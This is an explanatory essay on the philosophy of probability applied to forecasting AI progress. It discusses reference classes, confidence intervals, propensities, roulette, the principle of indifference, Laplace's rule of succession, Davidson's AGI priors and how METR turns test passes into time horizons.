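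Both classes are defensible. The 23-month stretches concern exactly the quantity in the question, but they overlap. Only three non-overlapping stretches fit in the seven years from 2019 to early 2026, so the 60% is based on much less evidence than it seems to be. The predictions are more numerous and more independent of one another, but most of the people who made them had no series of measurements to extrapolate.

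Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The stretches are the narrower class, and one could narrow it further to stretches since 2023, when AI companies were spending far more. But that period has room for only one complete stretch without overlap. The rule doesn't specify how many cases make the statistics reliable, and the two forecasters would argue about that.

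Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every account of probability, not only frequentism, either faces the reference class problem or avoids it by giving no guidance. If probability is a physical tendency, the same toss may have one tendency when described as "a toss of this coin" and another when described as "a toss of this coin at exactly this speed". If probability is a share of equally likely possibilities, it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, it depends on which evidence one includes.

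A strict subjectivist avoids the reference class problem, because a forecaster who only reports a credence doesn't need a reference class. But strict subjectivism doesn't tell the forecaster what credence to have. Most sensible people would add that credences should match known frequencies, and a subjectivist who adds this has to say which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the similar point that calling an individual case's probability a credence leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain it.

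Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The probability of "yes" given that this is a 23-month stretch in METR's series is 60%, and the probability given that it is a prediction of a milestone within two years is 25%. These don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different facts about the same question. Hájek admits that this removes only part of the problem, since the forecaster still has to decide which conditional probability to act on.

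No past case shares every feature of the present one, so a reference class defined by everything the forecaster knows would contain only the case being forecast. The forecaster has to leave out what is irrelevant, but Hájek (2023) observes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is unclear how to tell what is relevant without already having probabilities.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical or machine-learning tools can keep the reference class problem small overall when they predict many individual probabilities together, though they can't solve it for any one individual. This applies to a hospital that predicts the outcomes of 50,000 patients, but someone forecasting the one-month horizon has only one case to predict.

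Choosing a class takes the same judgement of similarity as treating results as exchangeable, so frequentists have no advantage over subjectivists here.

### What a 95% confidence interval means

Frequentists can still say something exact about uncertain estimates. Suppose a model would succeed on 60% of all the tasks of some kind, which its testers don't know. They pick 100 of these tasks at random, find the share p that the model solves, and calculate the interval

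p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100).

If the model solves 56 tasks, the interval runs from about 46% to 66% and contains the true value. If it solves 72, the interval runs from about 63% to 81% and does not contain it. "95% confidence" means only that over many repetitions, each with 100 new tasks, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value.

The 95% therefore describes the procedure, and any particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't. Suppose someone ignores the model and rolls a 20-sided die, reporting that the success rate is between 0% and 100% on a roll of 1 to 19, and above 100% on a 20. This procedure is right 95% of the time, but nobody who hears "above 100%" should be 95% confident in it. With a sensible procedure and plenty of data, someone with no strong prior opinion will often have a credence of about 95% in the reported interval, so confusing the procedure's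 95% with a credence usually does little harm.

Interpreting an interval requires knowing what is repeated. For the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, each repetition would give the same model a new set of similar tasks. METR imitates this by resampling the tasks it already has. This makes reasonable sense, although nobody has defined the full collection of tasks from which METR's are supposed to be a sample.

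Repetitions are harder to find for the interval around METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. Although one can imagine testing the same models on other benchmarks, nobody can observe Anthropic going through the year after October 2025 again with different ideas and luck.

For a forecast of the one-month horizon, the repetitions would be other histories of the whole AI industry. Statisticians usually replace them with a model in which the time horizon follows a fixed line and each new system deviates from it at random. The resulting 95% interval would cover the outcome in about 95% of the histories that the model generates. The interval does not account for a war, a ban or a lasting acceleration unless the model includes them.

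Forecasters can repeat a method by applying it to many past questions and counting how often its intervals contained the outcome. The result is a real frequency, but it applies to the next question only if that question resembles the old ones, which is the reference class problem again.

### Chance as a tendency

Some philosophers think that probability is a tendency in the physical set-up and that frequencies are only evidence of it. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", like a person's habit, and that only an endless series of throws would show it fully. Karl Popper developed the idea in the 1950s under the name *propensity*. He wanted to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics such as "this radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years". He attributed the tendency to the whole experimental arrangement, not to the object alone.

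In Popper's early version, a propensity is the tendency of repeatable conditions to produce a certain frequency in a long series. Like von Mises's theory, this doesn't help with the one-month question, because nobody can repeat the conditions. Ronald Giere and other philosophers, and Popper himself in his later work, allowed a propensity to produce a particular result on a single occasion. On that version, the present state of the AI industry could have a 60% tendency to lead to a "yes", even though that state will occur only once.

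David Lewis's *Principal Principle* implies that if such a chance existed, a forecaster who knew it and had no further information about the outcome should have a credence equal to it. But nobody has proposed a way to measure the propensity of an industry. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about single-case propensities are untestable in general. Other critics compare these claims to a doctor's claim in one of Molière's plays that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

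Paul Humphreys raised a different objection in 1985. The rules of probability let us use the probability that a sick patient tests positive to calculate the probability that a patient who tests positive is sick. The first may describe a physical tendency, but the second can't, because a test result doesn't cause the sickness that preceded it.

Forecasters often do this. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a forecaster thought that a reading of 80 hours in the summer of 2027 was 80% likely if the answer turned out to be "yes". The 80% makes sense as a credence, but as a propensity it would be a tendency of conditions in December to produce a measurement the summer before. So even someone who believes in propensities needs another kind of probability to learn from evidence.

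### Why gamblers agree about roulette

A roulette wheel is a clearer example of physical chance because we can see where the probability comes from. The force of the spin and the friction almost completely determine the result, by the laws of mechanics. Yet people who know neither quantity agree that red and black are about equally likely, and casinos make money by relying on those odds.

Henri Poincaré asked in 1899, "How shall we know that two possible cases are equally probable?", as *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) recounts. He answered with the *method of arbitrary functions*, which shows that almost any probability distribution over the ways of spinning a roulette wheel gives nearly the same probabilities for the colours. According to *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013), the philosopher Johannes von Kries already had the idea, but without a proof. Émile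 Borel and Maurice Fréchet later proved the result under weaker conditions, and Eberhard Hopf extended it to other mechanical systems.

On a roulette wheel, a slightly harder spin changes the result from red to black, and one slightly harder still changes it back to red. A croupier may have a habit of spinning hard or gently, but can't control the spin finely enough to favour a colour. So whatever the croupier's habit, about half of the spins will end on red.

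One can work out how close to one half the probability must be. Imagine a wheel with equal sectors, alternately red and black, each of width w, measured as a fraction of a full turn. (Real wheels also have a green zero, which I leave out here.) 

Suppose the wheel's total rotation, from the croupier's push to the stop, has a probability density with a single peak of height M. Density here means probability per turn, so the probability that the total rotation falls within a given range of width w is at most w × M.

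When the sectors are listed in the order in which they pass the pointer, turn after turn, one of them has the largest probability, m. We can assume it is red. Because the density has only one peak, the probabilities never rise with distance from this sector in either direction.

1. Moving to the right, the next sector is black, then red, then black again. Each black sector is at least as probable as the red one after it, so on this side black is ahead of red or level with it.
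2. Black's lead on this side can't exceed the probability of the first black sector, because each later red sector is at least as probable as the black one after it. The lead is therefore between 0 and m.
3. The same is true on the left, so black's lead from the two sides together is between 0 and 2m.
4. Red has m from the central sector. Subtracting black's lead leaves a difference between red and black that is somewhere from −m to +m.

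If the most probable sector is black, the same argument works with the colours exchanged. Since m is at most w × M,

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ w × M.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(red) differs from 1/2 by half of this difference. P(red) is therefore within (w × M)/2 of 1/2.

The table applies the tighter bound to a density that rises linearly to its peak and then falls linearly. The peak's height is 2 divided by the range of the rotation in turns.

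| Wheel and spin | Sector width w | Peak density M | w × M | P(red) is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 sectors, 5 to 11 turns | 1/36 | 1/3 | 0.009 | 49.5% and 50.5% |
| 36 sectors, 3 to 5 turns | 1/36 | 1 | 0.028 | 48.6% and 51.4% |
| 2 sectors, 3 to 5 turns | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% and 75% |
| 36 sectors, a machine accurate to a twentieth of a turn | 1/36 | 40 | 1.1 | 0% and 100% |

The croupiers in the first two rows have quite different habits, but a gambler can ignore the difference. In the third row the sectors are so wide that the croupier's habit matters. In the last row the spin is so precise that someone who knew the machine's setting might be able to predict the colour.

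Poincaré's own theorem describes what happens as the number of sectors grows without limit. *Less is Different* (2011) states it for any density whose slope stays below some fixed value. However large that value is, enough sectors will bring the probability of each colour as close to one half as one likes. Michael Strevens, who revived the method among philosophers in his book *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), is wary of relying on such limits because real wheels have finitely many sectors. The bound above avoids that worry because it holds for any number of sectors.

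Philosophers disagree about whether the method produces objective chances. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) lists Abrams, Strevens, Rosenthal and Hoefer among those who think the method gives such chances a physical basis, and de Canson as a critic. The method needs something to rule out very narrow densities like the machine's. If only the gambler's opinion rules them out, the probability of one half seems to be an opinion too.

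Still, gamblers need to agree on very little about the spin to agree closely on the probability of each colour. Two forecasters of AI progress may not have even that much agreement about what causes it.

### Repeated runs of one model

Some probabilities in AI resemble the wheel's. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a program then picks one using a *pseudo-random* number generator, an algorithm that produces numbers with no obvious pattern from a starting number called a seed. The model would produce the same text again if the seed and computing conditions were identical, but with a different seed it may take another approach and fail at a task it had just solved.

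The random number generator works much like the spin. It is deterministic, but tiny changes in the seed lead to very different numbers, and almost any ordinary way of choosing seeds gives about the same success rate. If testers keep the model, the task and the tools fixed, they can repeat the run as many times as their budget allows. After 10,000 runs with a 60% success rate, the 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point either side of 60%.

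The wheel's equal sectors give the probabilities before anyone spins it, but nobody can work out a model's success rate on a programming task by looking at its parameters. Testers have to run the task and count successes, and a small number of runs leaves a lot of doubt. With METR's six runs per task, a model whose true success rate on a task is 90% will still succeed every time in 53% of cases, so a model would probably sometimes fail some of the tasks it solved in all six runs.

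People easily confuse a success rate, such as "this model has a 60% chance of solving this task", with a forecast, such as "there is a 60% chance that some model will have a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027". Running the model more times makes the estimate of its success rate more precise, but does almost nothing to improve the forecast, which is about systems that developers haven't built yet. Even if the time horizon of every existing model were measured perfectly, the forecaster would still have to assume something about how the next models will compare.

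### Repeated training runs

Developers can also repeat a model's training, at least when it is small. The seed then determines the network's initial parameters and often the order of the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated training many times in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* to investigate why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get bigger.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, differing only in random seed. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks handling the longer sums well and others failing badly. The share of successful networks rose fairly gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network at each size, as is usual, could easily have seen a sudden jump where one size happened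 to fail and the next to succeed.

Training large language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut. They took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. The following results are for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters:

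- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero, because the model hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.
- With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for random guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached at least about the guessing level in every run with the 10% mixture.

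Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error. They did this because some researchers have argued that sudden abilities are an illusion produced by all-or-nothing scoring. With the 10% mixture, the probability of such a pattern arising from a single cluster was less than one in a thousand in a statistical test.

"The probability that a run like this learns the format" has a clear meaning as a frequency, because anyone with the computers can do another 80 runs. The reference class problem is mild, since the experimenters decide what stays fixed and what varies.

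It is less clear how much this matters for the most advanced systems. The experiments used small models and abilities that those models could only just learn, and the larger Qwen model was much more consistent. The overall training error also formed a single smooth cluster across seeds. If the same holds for bigger systems, the seed could determine whether a new model has a particular skill, but a time horizon averages over many tasks, so much of that variation would probably cancel out. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and the companies are unlikely to repeat such an expensive training run 80 times.

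### One history of AI progress

The one-month question depends on the whole industry, including how much companies invest, how many chips they can buy, which research ideas work and whether governments intervene. Nobody can rerun this history with another seed. It might still resemble the wheel in one important way, which is that forecasters with different opinions about the causes would arrive at nearly the same probability.

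That would require the answer to alternate between "yes" and "no" with small changes in the causes. A little more investment would have to change it from "no" to "yes", and a little more would have to change it back. This is very implausible, because more investment and better ideas generally bring the horizon closer. The circumstances that lead to "yes" probably form one large region and those that lead to "no" another, like a wheel divided into only two sectors.

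If growth is steady, the answer is "yes" for any doubling time below the required value of about six months and "no" for any above it. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over doubling times from three to seven months would give "yes" a 75% chance, because three of the four months in that range are below six. Another who spreads it evenly from five to nine months would give 25%.

The forecasters' distributions are equally smooth and wide. Moving the distribution by two months changes the forecast from 75% to 25%, whereas a comparable shift on a finely divided wheel would have made almost no difference. The forecasters can't expect the physical set-up to cancel out their disagreement, so they have to argue about the doubling time itself.

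The situation may look more like roulette near the deadline. If the record stands at 160 hours in December 2027, the outcome could depend on the random seed of one training run, on whether a company releases a model before or after Christmas, or on which tasks METR included. People with very different views about AI might then reasonably agree on roughly even odds. A year earlier, the speed of progress matters far more than any of these accidents, and there is no known symmetry from which to calculate its probability.

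## Probabilities derived from ignorance

Someone who has never studied a roulette wheel would probably still give red and black the same probability, because they know of no reason to favour either. The *principle of indifference* is the general rule that possibilities should get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them over the others. If this rule worked for AI forecasts, it would hardly matter that the causes of progress are not understood, because a forecaster could calculate a probability from that ignorance.

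The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace based his definition of probability on this idea in the early nineteenth century. He defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases, and by "equally possible" he meant that we are equally uncertain about them. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), in a chapter mostly about how it goes wrong.

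The principle of indifference looks more reliable than it is when the example is a fair die. The philosopher John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously so that each face is equally likely. A gambler who gives each face a probability of one sixth for that reason is relying on knowledge about dice. A gambler relying on indifference alone would also give one sixth to each face of a loaded die if they didn't know which face it favoured. That is a sensible credence for the first throw, but a very poor estimate of how often each face will come up in a thousand throws.

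### Dividing up the possibilities

Keynes imagined a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, when we have no idea which. If we apply the principle of indifference and treat the three as equally likely, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. But we could equally describe the options as France and the British Isles, and then the probability is 1/2.

The one-month question has the same problem. If the possibilities are "yes" and "no", indifference gives "yes" 50%. Assuming the question is still open when 2027 begins, splitting "yes" into the first and second halves of the year raises its probability to 67%. Listing "yes" separately for each of four companies, with a single "no", would give 80%.

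These differences can change what somebody ought to do. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) has an example with two options and two possible states of the world. The first option is worth 8 in one state and 2 in the other, and the second is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option is better. If the second state is split into two states that differ only in a detail that affects neither option, each of the three states gets a probability of one third. The first option then averages 4 and the second averages 5, so the second is better.

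Keynes wanted to apply the principle only to possibilities that nobody can divide further in the same way. That works for the faces of a die, but a length or a date has no smallest parts. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had already shown in 1889 how much trouble this causes. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on its edge) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it with its corners on the edge. One can defend three answers:

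- If one end of the chord is at a corner of the triangle and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the edge, the answer is 1/3, because the long chords end on the opposite third of the edge.
- A chord is long enough if its midpoint is within half a radius of the centre. If every distance up to a full radius is equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because a circle of half the radius has a quarter of the area.

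The philosopher Bas van Fraassen later gave a simpler example. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about them. If we treat all side lengths as equally likely, the probability that the next cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre. The same outcome therefore has a probability of 1/4 if we treat all face areas as equally likely, and 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely.

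The cube factory problem arises whenever forecasters extrapolate a trend. In an invented example, the one-month question has 18 months left to run, and a "yes" requires the record to double four more times, from about 10.4 hours to 167. The forecaster is sure that the doubling time is steady and lies between 3 and 9 months, but has no idea where in that range it falls. Four doublings in 18 months require a doubling time of 4.5 months or less. Those values cover 1.5 months of the six-month range, so treating every doubling time in the range as equally likely gives "yes" a probability of 25%.

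Another forecaster expresses the same opinion in doublings per year. A doubling time of 9 months is 1⅓ doublings a year, 3 months is 4, and 4.5 months is 2⅔. Since 2⅔ is halfway between 1⅓ and 4, this forecaster gets 50%. A third forecaster considers how long the record will be at the deadline. It will have doubled between two and six times by then, which puts it between about 42 and 668 hours. Spreading probability evenly over those hours gives 80%.

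| Quantity with evenly spread probability | Range | Values that mean "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 to 9 months | 4.5 months or less | 25% |
| Doublings per year | 1⅓ to 4 | 2⅔ or more | 50% |
| Record at the deadline | 42 to 668 hours | 167 hours or more | 80% |

The three forecasters agree about every fact and have the same evidence. Each has a coherent set of credences.

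### Jaynes's two repairs

E. T. Jaynes, the physicist who named the mind projection fallacy, thought that probabilities should be objective, meaning that two people with the same information must assign the same probability. Philosophers call this view *objective Bayesianism*. To make it work, Jaynes needed a way to choose between the rows of such a table.

The first of Jaynes's two methods is to find changes that leave a problem essentially the same, and to require that the probabilities stay the same too. He tried it on Bertrand's chords in 1973, treating the chords as long straws thrown at a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle is slightly bigger or a little to the left. Jaynes showed that only an even spread over the chord's distance from the centre meets this requirement, which gives a probability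 of 1/2. He and a colleague then threw broom straws at a circle, and the results from the 128 that landed across it agreed well with his answer.

The result depends largely on how the straws are thrown. People can't aim straws precisely enough to favour one position of the circle over another, much as a croupier can't favour red. If they instead threw darts at the circle and drew the chord with its midpoint at each dart, they would get about 1/4.

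For a quantity like the doubling time, Jaynes would consider a change of units. Two people who know nothing about the doubling time should have the same distribution for it, even if one counts in months and the other in weeks. The only density that passes this test is proportional to 1/T, where T is the doubling time. It gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a doubling time of 2 to 4 months is as likely as one of 4 to 8 months. If the forecaster then learns that T is between 3 and 9 months, the probability of "yes" is

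ln(4.5/3) / ln(9/3) = 0.405/1.099, or about 37%.

Doublings per year also give 37%, so the first two rows of the table no longer disagree. However, the record at the deadline also has units, and someone could apply the same argument to hours and minutes. Spreading probability evenly over ratios of the record means spreading it evenly over the number of doublings, from two to six. At least four doublings are needed, so the answer is 50%. The method removes the disagreement only after someone has chosen which quantity to apply it to.

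Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, also doubts that the two people with different units know the same things. If one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, each knows that the first person's number will be a sixtieth of the second's. Jaynes has to assume that this difference doesn't matter, which is plausible but can't be derived from ignorance.

Jaynes's second method uses *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p1 to pn, it is

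H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + … + pn ln pn).

Under the rule of *maximum entropy*, a forecaster writes down what they know as constraints on the probabilities, then chooses the distribution with the largest entropy, H, among those that satisfy the constraints. If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1, each possibility gets the same probability, as in the principle of indifference.

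Suppose the doubling time can be only 3, 6 or 9 months. Without further constraints, maximum entropy gives each value a probability of one third. If the forecaster also knows that the average should be 5 months, the probabilities become 51.4%, 30.5% and 18.1%. With a fixed average and evenly spaced values, each probability is the same fraction of the one before, here about 59%. Only the 3-month value is fast enough for four doublings in 18 months, so the probability of four doublings in that time is about 51%.

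A forecaster might reasonably have stated the constraint as a rate instead, since a doubling every 5 months is 2.4 doublings a year. But an average of 2.4 doublings a year is a different constraint from an average doubling time of 5 months, because the average of several rates differs from the rate at the average doubling time. With the new constraint, the three probabilities become about 32%, 34% and 35%, and the probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 32%.

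So the forecaster has to choose the list of possibilities and then the constraint. With a continuous range and no constraint on the average, maximum entropy again gives 25% when applied to the doubling time, but 50% when applied to doublings per year. Jaynes dealt with this by adding a reference distribution to the formula for continuous quantities. The forecaster then has to find a reference distribution, for example from a symmetry, which means using the first method again.

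Maximum entropy is still useful if the forecaster has good reasons for the constraints. It keeps them from adding opinions they have not written down, and it makes clear which opinions they started from.

### The rule of succession

Indifference also leads to a rule for events that have never happened. Laplace asked how probable a sunrise tomorrow is for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success θ, and considered all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. In de Finetti's terms, he judged the days exchangeable and chose a uniform μ.

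For AI, the interesting case is a series of failures. One can derive the rule by imagining that a computer draws θ at random between 0 and 1, and then draws another such number for each trial. A trial succeeds if its number is below θ. All n trials fail exactly when θ is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next trial fails after n failures:

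(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After s successes in n trials, Laplace's *rule of succession* gives the next trial a probability of success of (s + 1)/(n + 2). If all n trials failed, this is 1/(n + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the rule as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, to allow for the possibility of either.

The imaginary results give the first trial a probability of 1/2. Somebody who expects success to be harder can imagine one success and m − 1 failures instead, so that the first trial has a probability of 1/m. After n real failures the next trial has a probability of 1/(m + n). To find the probability that the next k trials all fail, multiply their probabilities of failure:

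(m+n−1)/(m+n) × (m+n)/(m+n+1) × … × (m+n+k−2)/(m+n+k−1).

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). The probability of at least one success is what remains:

P(success within k trials) = k/(m + n + k − 1).

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then is a trial at building AGI, a forecaster at the start of 2021 had seen 65 failures, and 16 more trials would take place by the end of 2036. With Laplace's value of m = 2, the probability of AGI by then is 16/82, or 19.5%. With m = 300, it is 16/380, or 4.2%.

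Laplace's value looks much worse when applied in 1956, because it would have given AGI a 50% probability in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. For the same ten years, two-year trials give 83% and monthly trials give 99%, although nothing about the research has changed. Keynes's example of France shows the same problem, except that the probability there depends on how territory is divided into countries rather than how time is divided into trials.

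By 2021, using monthly instead of yearly trials made little difference to the forecast for 2036. Laplace's rule gives 19.7% with monthly trials. But changing m from 2 to 300 still changed the forecast by more than a factor of four, and someone ignorant of the causes of progress has no reason to prefer either value.

### Davidson's forecast of AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to choose m for AGI. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined somebody who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly news of how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

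Davidson estimated the probability of success in the first year by comparing AGI with other difficult projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances that had been achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he chose a cautious estimate of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. He also derived a figure of about 1/170 from the yearly rate at which mathematicians had solved famous open conjectures, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all of his arguments for it fairly weak.

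Davidson replaced Laplace's prior with reference classes, so his forecast no longer rests on ignorance, and the word "semi-informative" in his title describes it accurately. However, using reference classes raises the problem of how to choose between them.

He also defined a trial in other ways, such as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to train a single system. Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, so there are more trials before 2036 under these definitions.

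| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

His central estimate combined the three versions with equal initial weights and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. He then used Bayes' rule to lower the weight of any version that had strongly expected AGI before 2021. The result was about an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

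Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible gives another reason to reject Laplace's m = 2. Suppose somebody in 1956 gives 20% to AGI being impossible. With a first-year probability of 1/300, six decades of failure raise this to 23%. With Laplace's first-year probability of 1/2, they raise it to about 94%, because such a long wait would be very unlikely if AGI were possible. Few people would draw so strong a conclusion from a few decades of unfinished research.

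A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the method useless because a "first trial" at AGI isn't a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Research does build on itself, and nobody could have completed AGI in 1956. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He kept the chance of success within the first century the same, and the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The unrealistic first year therefore matters less than the comment suggests. But the chance of success within a century is itself a judgement about hard projects in general, and the reader could fairly ask why anybody should trust it.

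Davidson left out the capabilities of AI systems, AI researchers' opinions, attempts to extrapolate progress, and estimates of how much of the work was done. He wanted a starting point that people could adjust with this evidence, and accepted that some would consider it the most important evidence.

The forecast has therefore fallen since 2021 despite progress in AI. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. In the simplest version, with yearly trials and m = 300, each further year without AGI subtracts one from the numerator of 16/380 and leaves the denominator unchanged. By the end of 2026 the probability is 10/380, or 2.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matter to this calculation only because they are not AGI, so a year in which the time horizon grew several times over has the same effect as a year in which every AI laboratory closed.

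Some of his assumptions about the inputs are also out of date. In the cautious version of his computing forecast, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Faster growth in computing power means more future trials but also more past failures, so one would have to redo the calculation to know the net effect.

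The evidence that Davidson left out probably matters much more. Suppose a forecaster starts from 4.6% and thinks the growth in time horizons since 2021 was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not. Bayes' rule then raises the probability to about 33%. The factor of ten is invented, and forecasters would argue about it, but a likelihood ratio near that size affects the forecast much more than the choice between 4% and 8% as a starting point.

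Davidson wrote that his method is less useful when forecasters can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. His example was the number of transistors on a chip, which people can extrapolate. In 2021 he had no comparable measure for AGI. The time horizon is at least a candidate for one, and it is the quantity forecasters want to predict in the one-month question. Working on the project also led Davidson to distrust priors justified by simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy, and he recommended looking for reference classes instead.

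### Can a probability express complete ignorance?

Norton thinks these paradoxes come from an assumption added to the principle of indifference, that the resulting degrees of belief must be probabilities. He thinks people are wrong to blame the principle itself. It seems to him almost too obvious to deny, because somebody with no reason to prefer one possibility to another should believe them equally.

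One of his arguments uses a pair of code books. A message about "land" and "sea" will arrive as a number, and every number that means a statement in the first book means its negation in the second. Someone expects to use the first book, where 6 means "sea", and then learns that they will use the second, where 6 means "not sea". If they are completely ignorant, this gives them no reason to believe message 6 more or less than before. So a completely ignorant person must believe every such statement exactly as much as its negation.

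Probabilities can't make each of three or more competing answers as credible as its negation. Suppose the possible answers to a question are "yes, in the first half of 2027", "yes, in the second half" and "no". If each is as credible as its negation, each has a probability of 50%, and the total is 150% instead of 100%. Norton concludes that complete ignorance means giving the same degree of belief to every statement that is neither certainly true nor certainly false. "France", "the British Isles" and "Ireland" then all get the same value. This isn't paradoxical, even though Ireland is part of the British Isles, because these values don't have to add up.

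Norton also argues that looking for more symmetries, as Jaynes did, can make things worse. Suppose all we know about a quantity x is that it lies between 0 and 1. We know just as much about 1 − x, which lies in the same range, so x must be as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8. But we also know just as much about 1 − √(2x − x²), which lies in the same range too and returns the original x when the formula is applied twice. It must therefore be as likely as x to be below 0.2, which happens exactly when x is above 0.4. So x must be as likely to be above 0.8 as above 0.4, which means the values between 0.4 and 0.8 have zero probability. Norton proves that such symmetries together remove the probability from every part of the range, so no distribution can respect them all.

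In his 1973 article, Jaynes admitted that some problems have too many symmetries to have any solution, and he considered it a major weakness of statistics that nobody could tell which problems were well posed. In *Probability Theory*, published posthumously in 2003, he answered that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a mathematical problem. A person has to specify which changes would leave their problem the same before they can work out a prior. Norton calls this circular because Jaynes dismisses the cases of great ignorance on the grounds that his methods can't handle them.

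The objective Bayesian can reply that nobody who asks a real question is completely ignorant. Economists who use these methods don't claim complete ignorance. *Ignorance and Indifference* (2019), an economics paper with the same title as Norton's, defends indifference as a disciplined way to make decisions when past data contain too few rare events. It relies on both of Jaynes's repairs.

Norton's alternative also has a serious practical drawback. He accepts that his ignorance value can't be added and doesn't change when updated by Bayes' rule. A forecaster who holds it can't say whether $25 or $50 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 on "yes", and will have trouble learning from METR's next measurement. Laplace's rule starts from a questionable prior, but a forecaster who uses it at least learns from the results. Norton is also dissatisfied with sets of probabilities and belief functions,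 two other ways of representing ignorance.

The two sides disagree less than one might expect about the forecasters who put the doubling time between 3 and 9 months. Norton would say that their ignorance doesn't support 25%, 37%, 50% or 80%, and Jaynes would tell them to describe what they know more precisely. They know that the record has grown roughly exponentially, which is a good reason not to spread probability evenly over hours, and so to drop the 80%. Choosing between the remaining numbers requires measuring how quickly the record has been doubling.

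## How test results become a capability trend

To measure how quickly the record has been doubling, researchers first have to turn many passes and failures into a length of time. For most of 2026 METR did this with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

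METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average would be five. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, as METR explains in its March 2026 analysis, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

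An AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. It assumes that the probability of success, p, falls with the task's length, t, along an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

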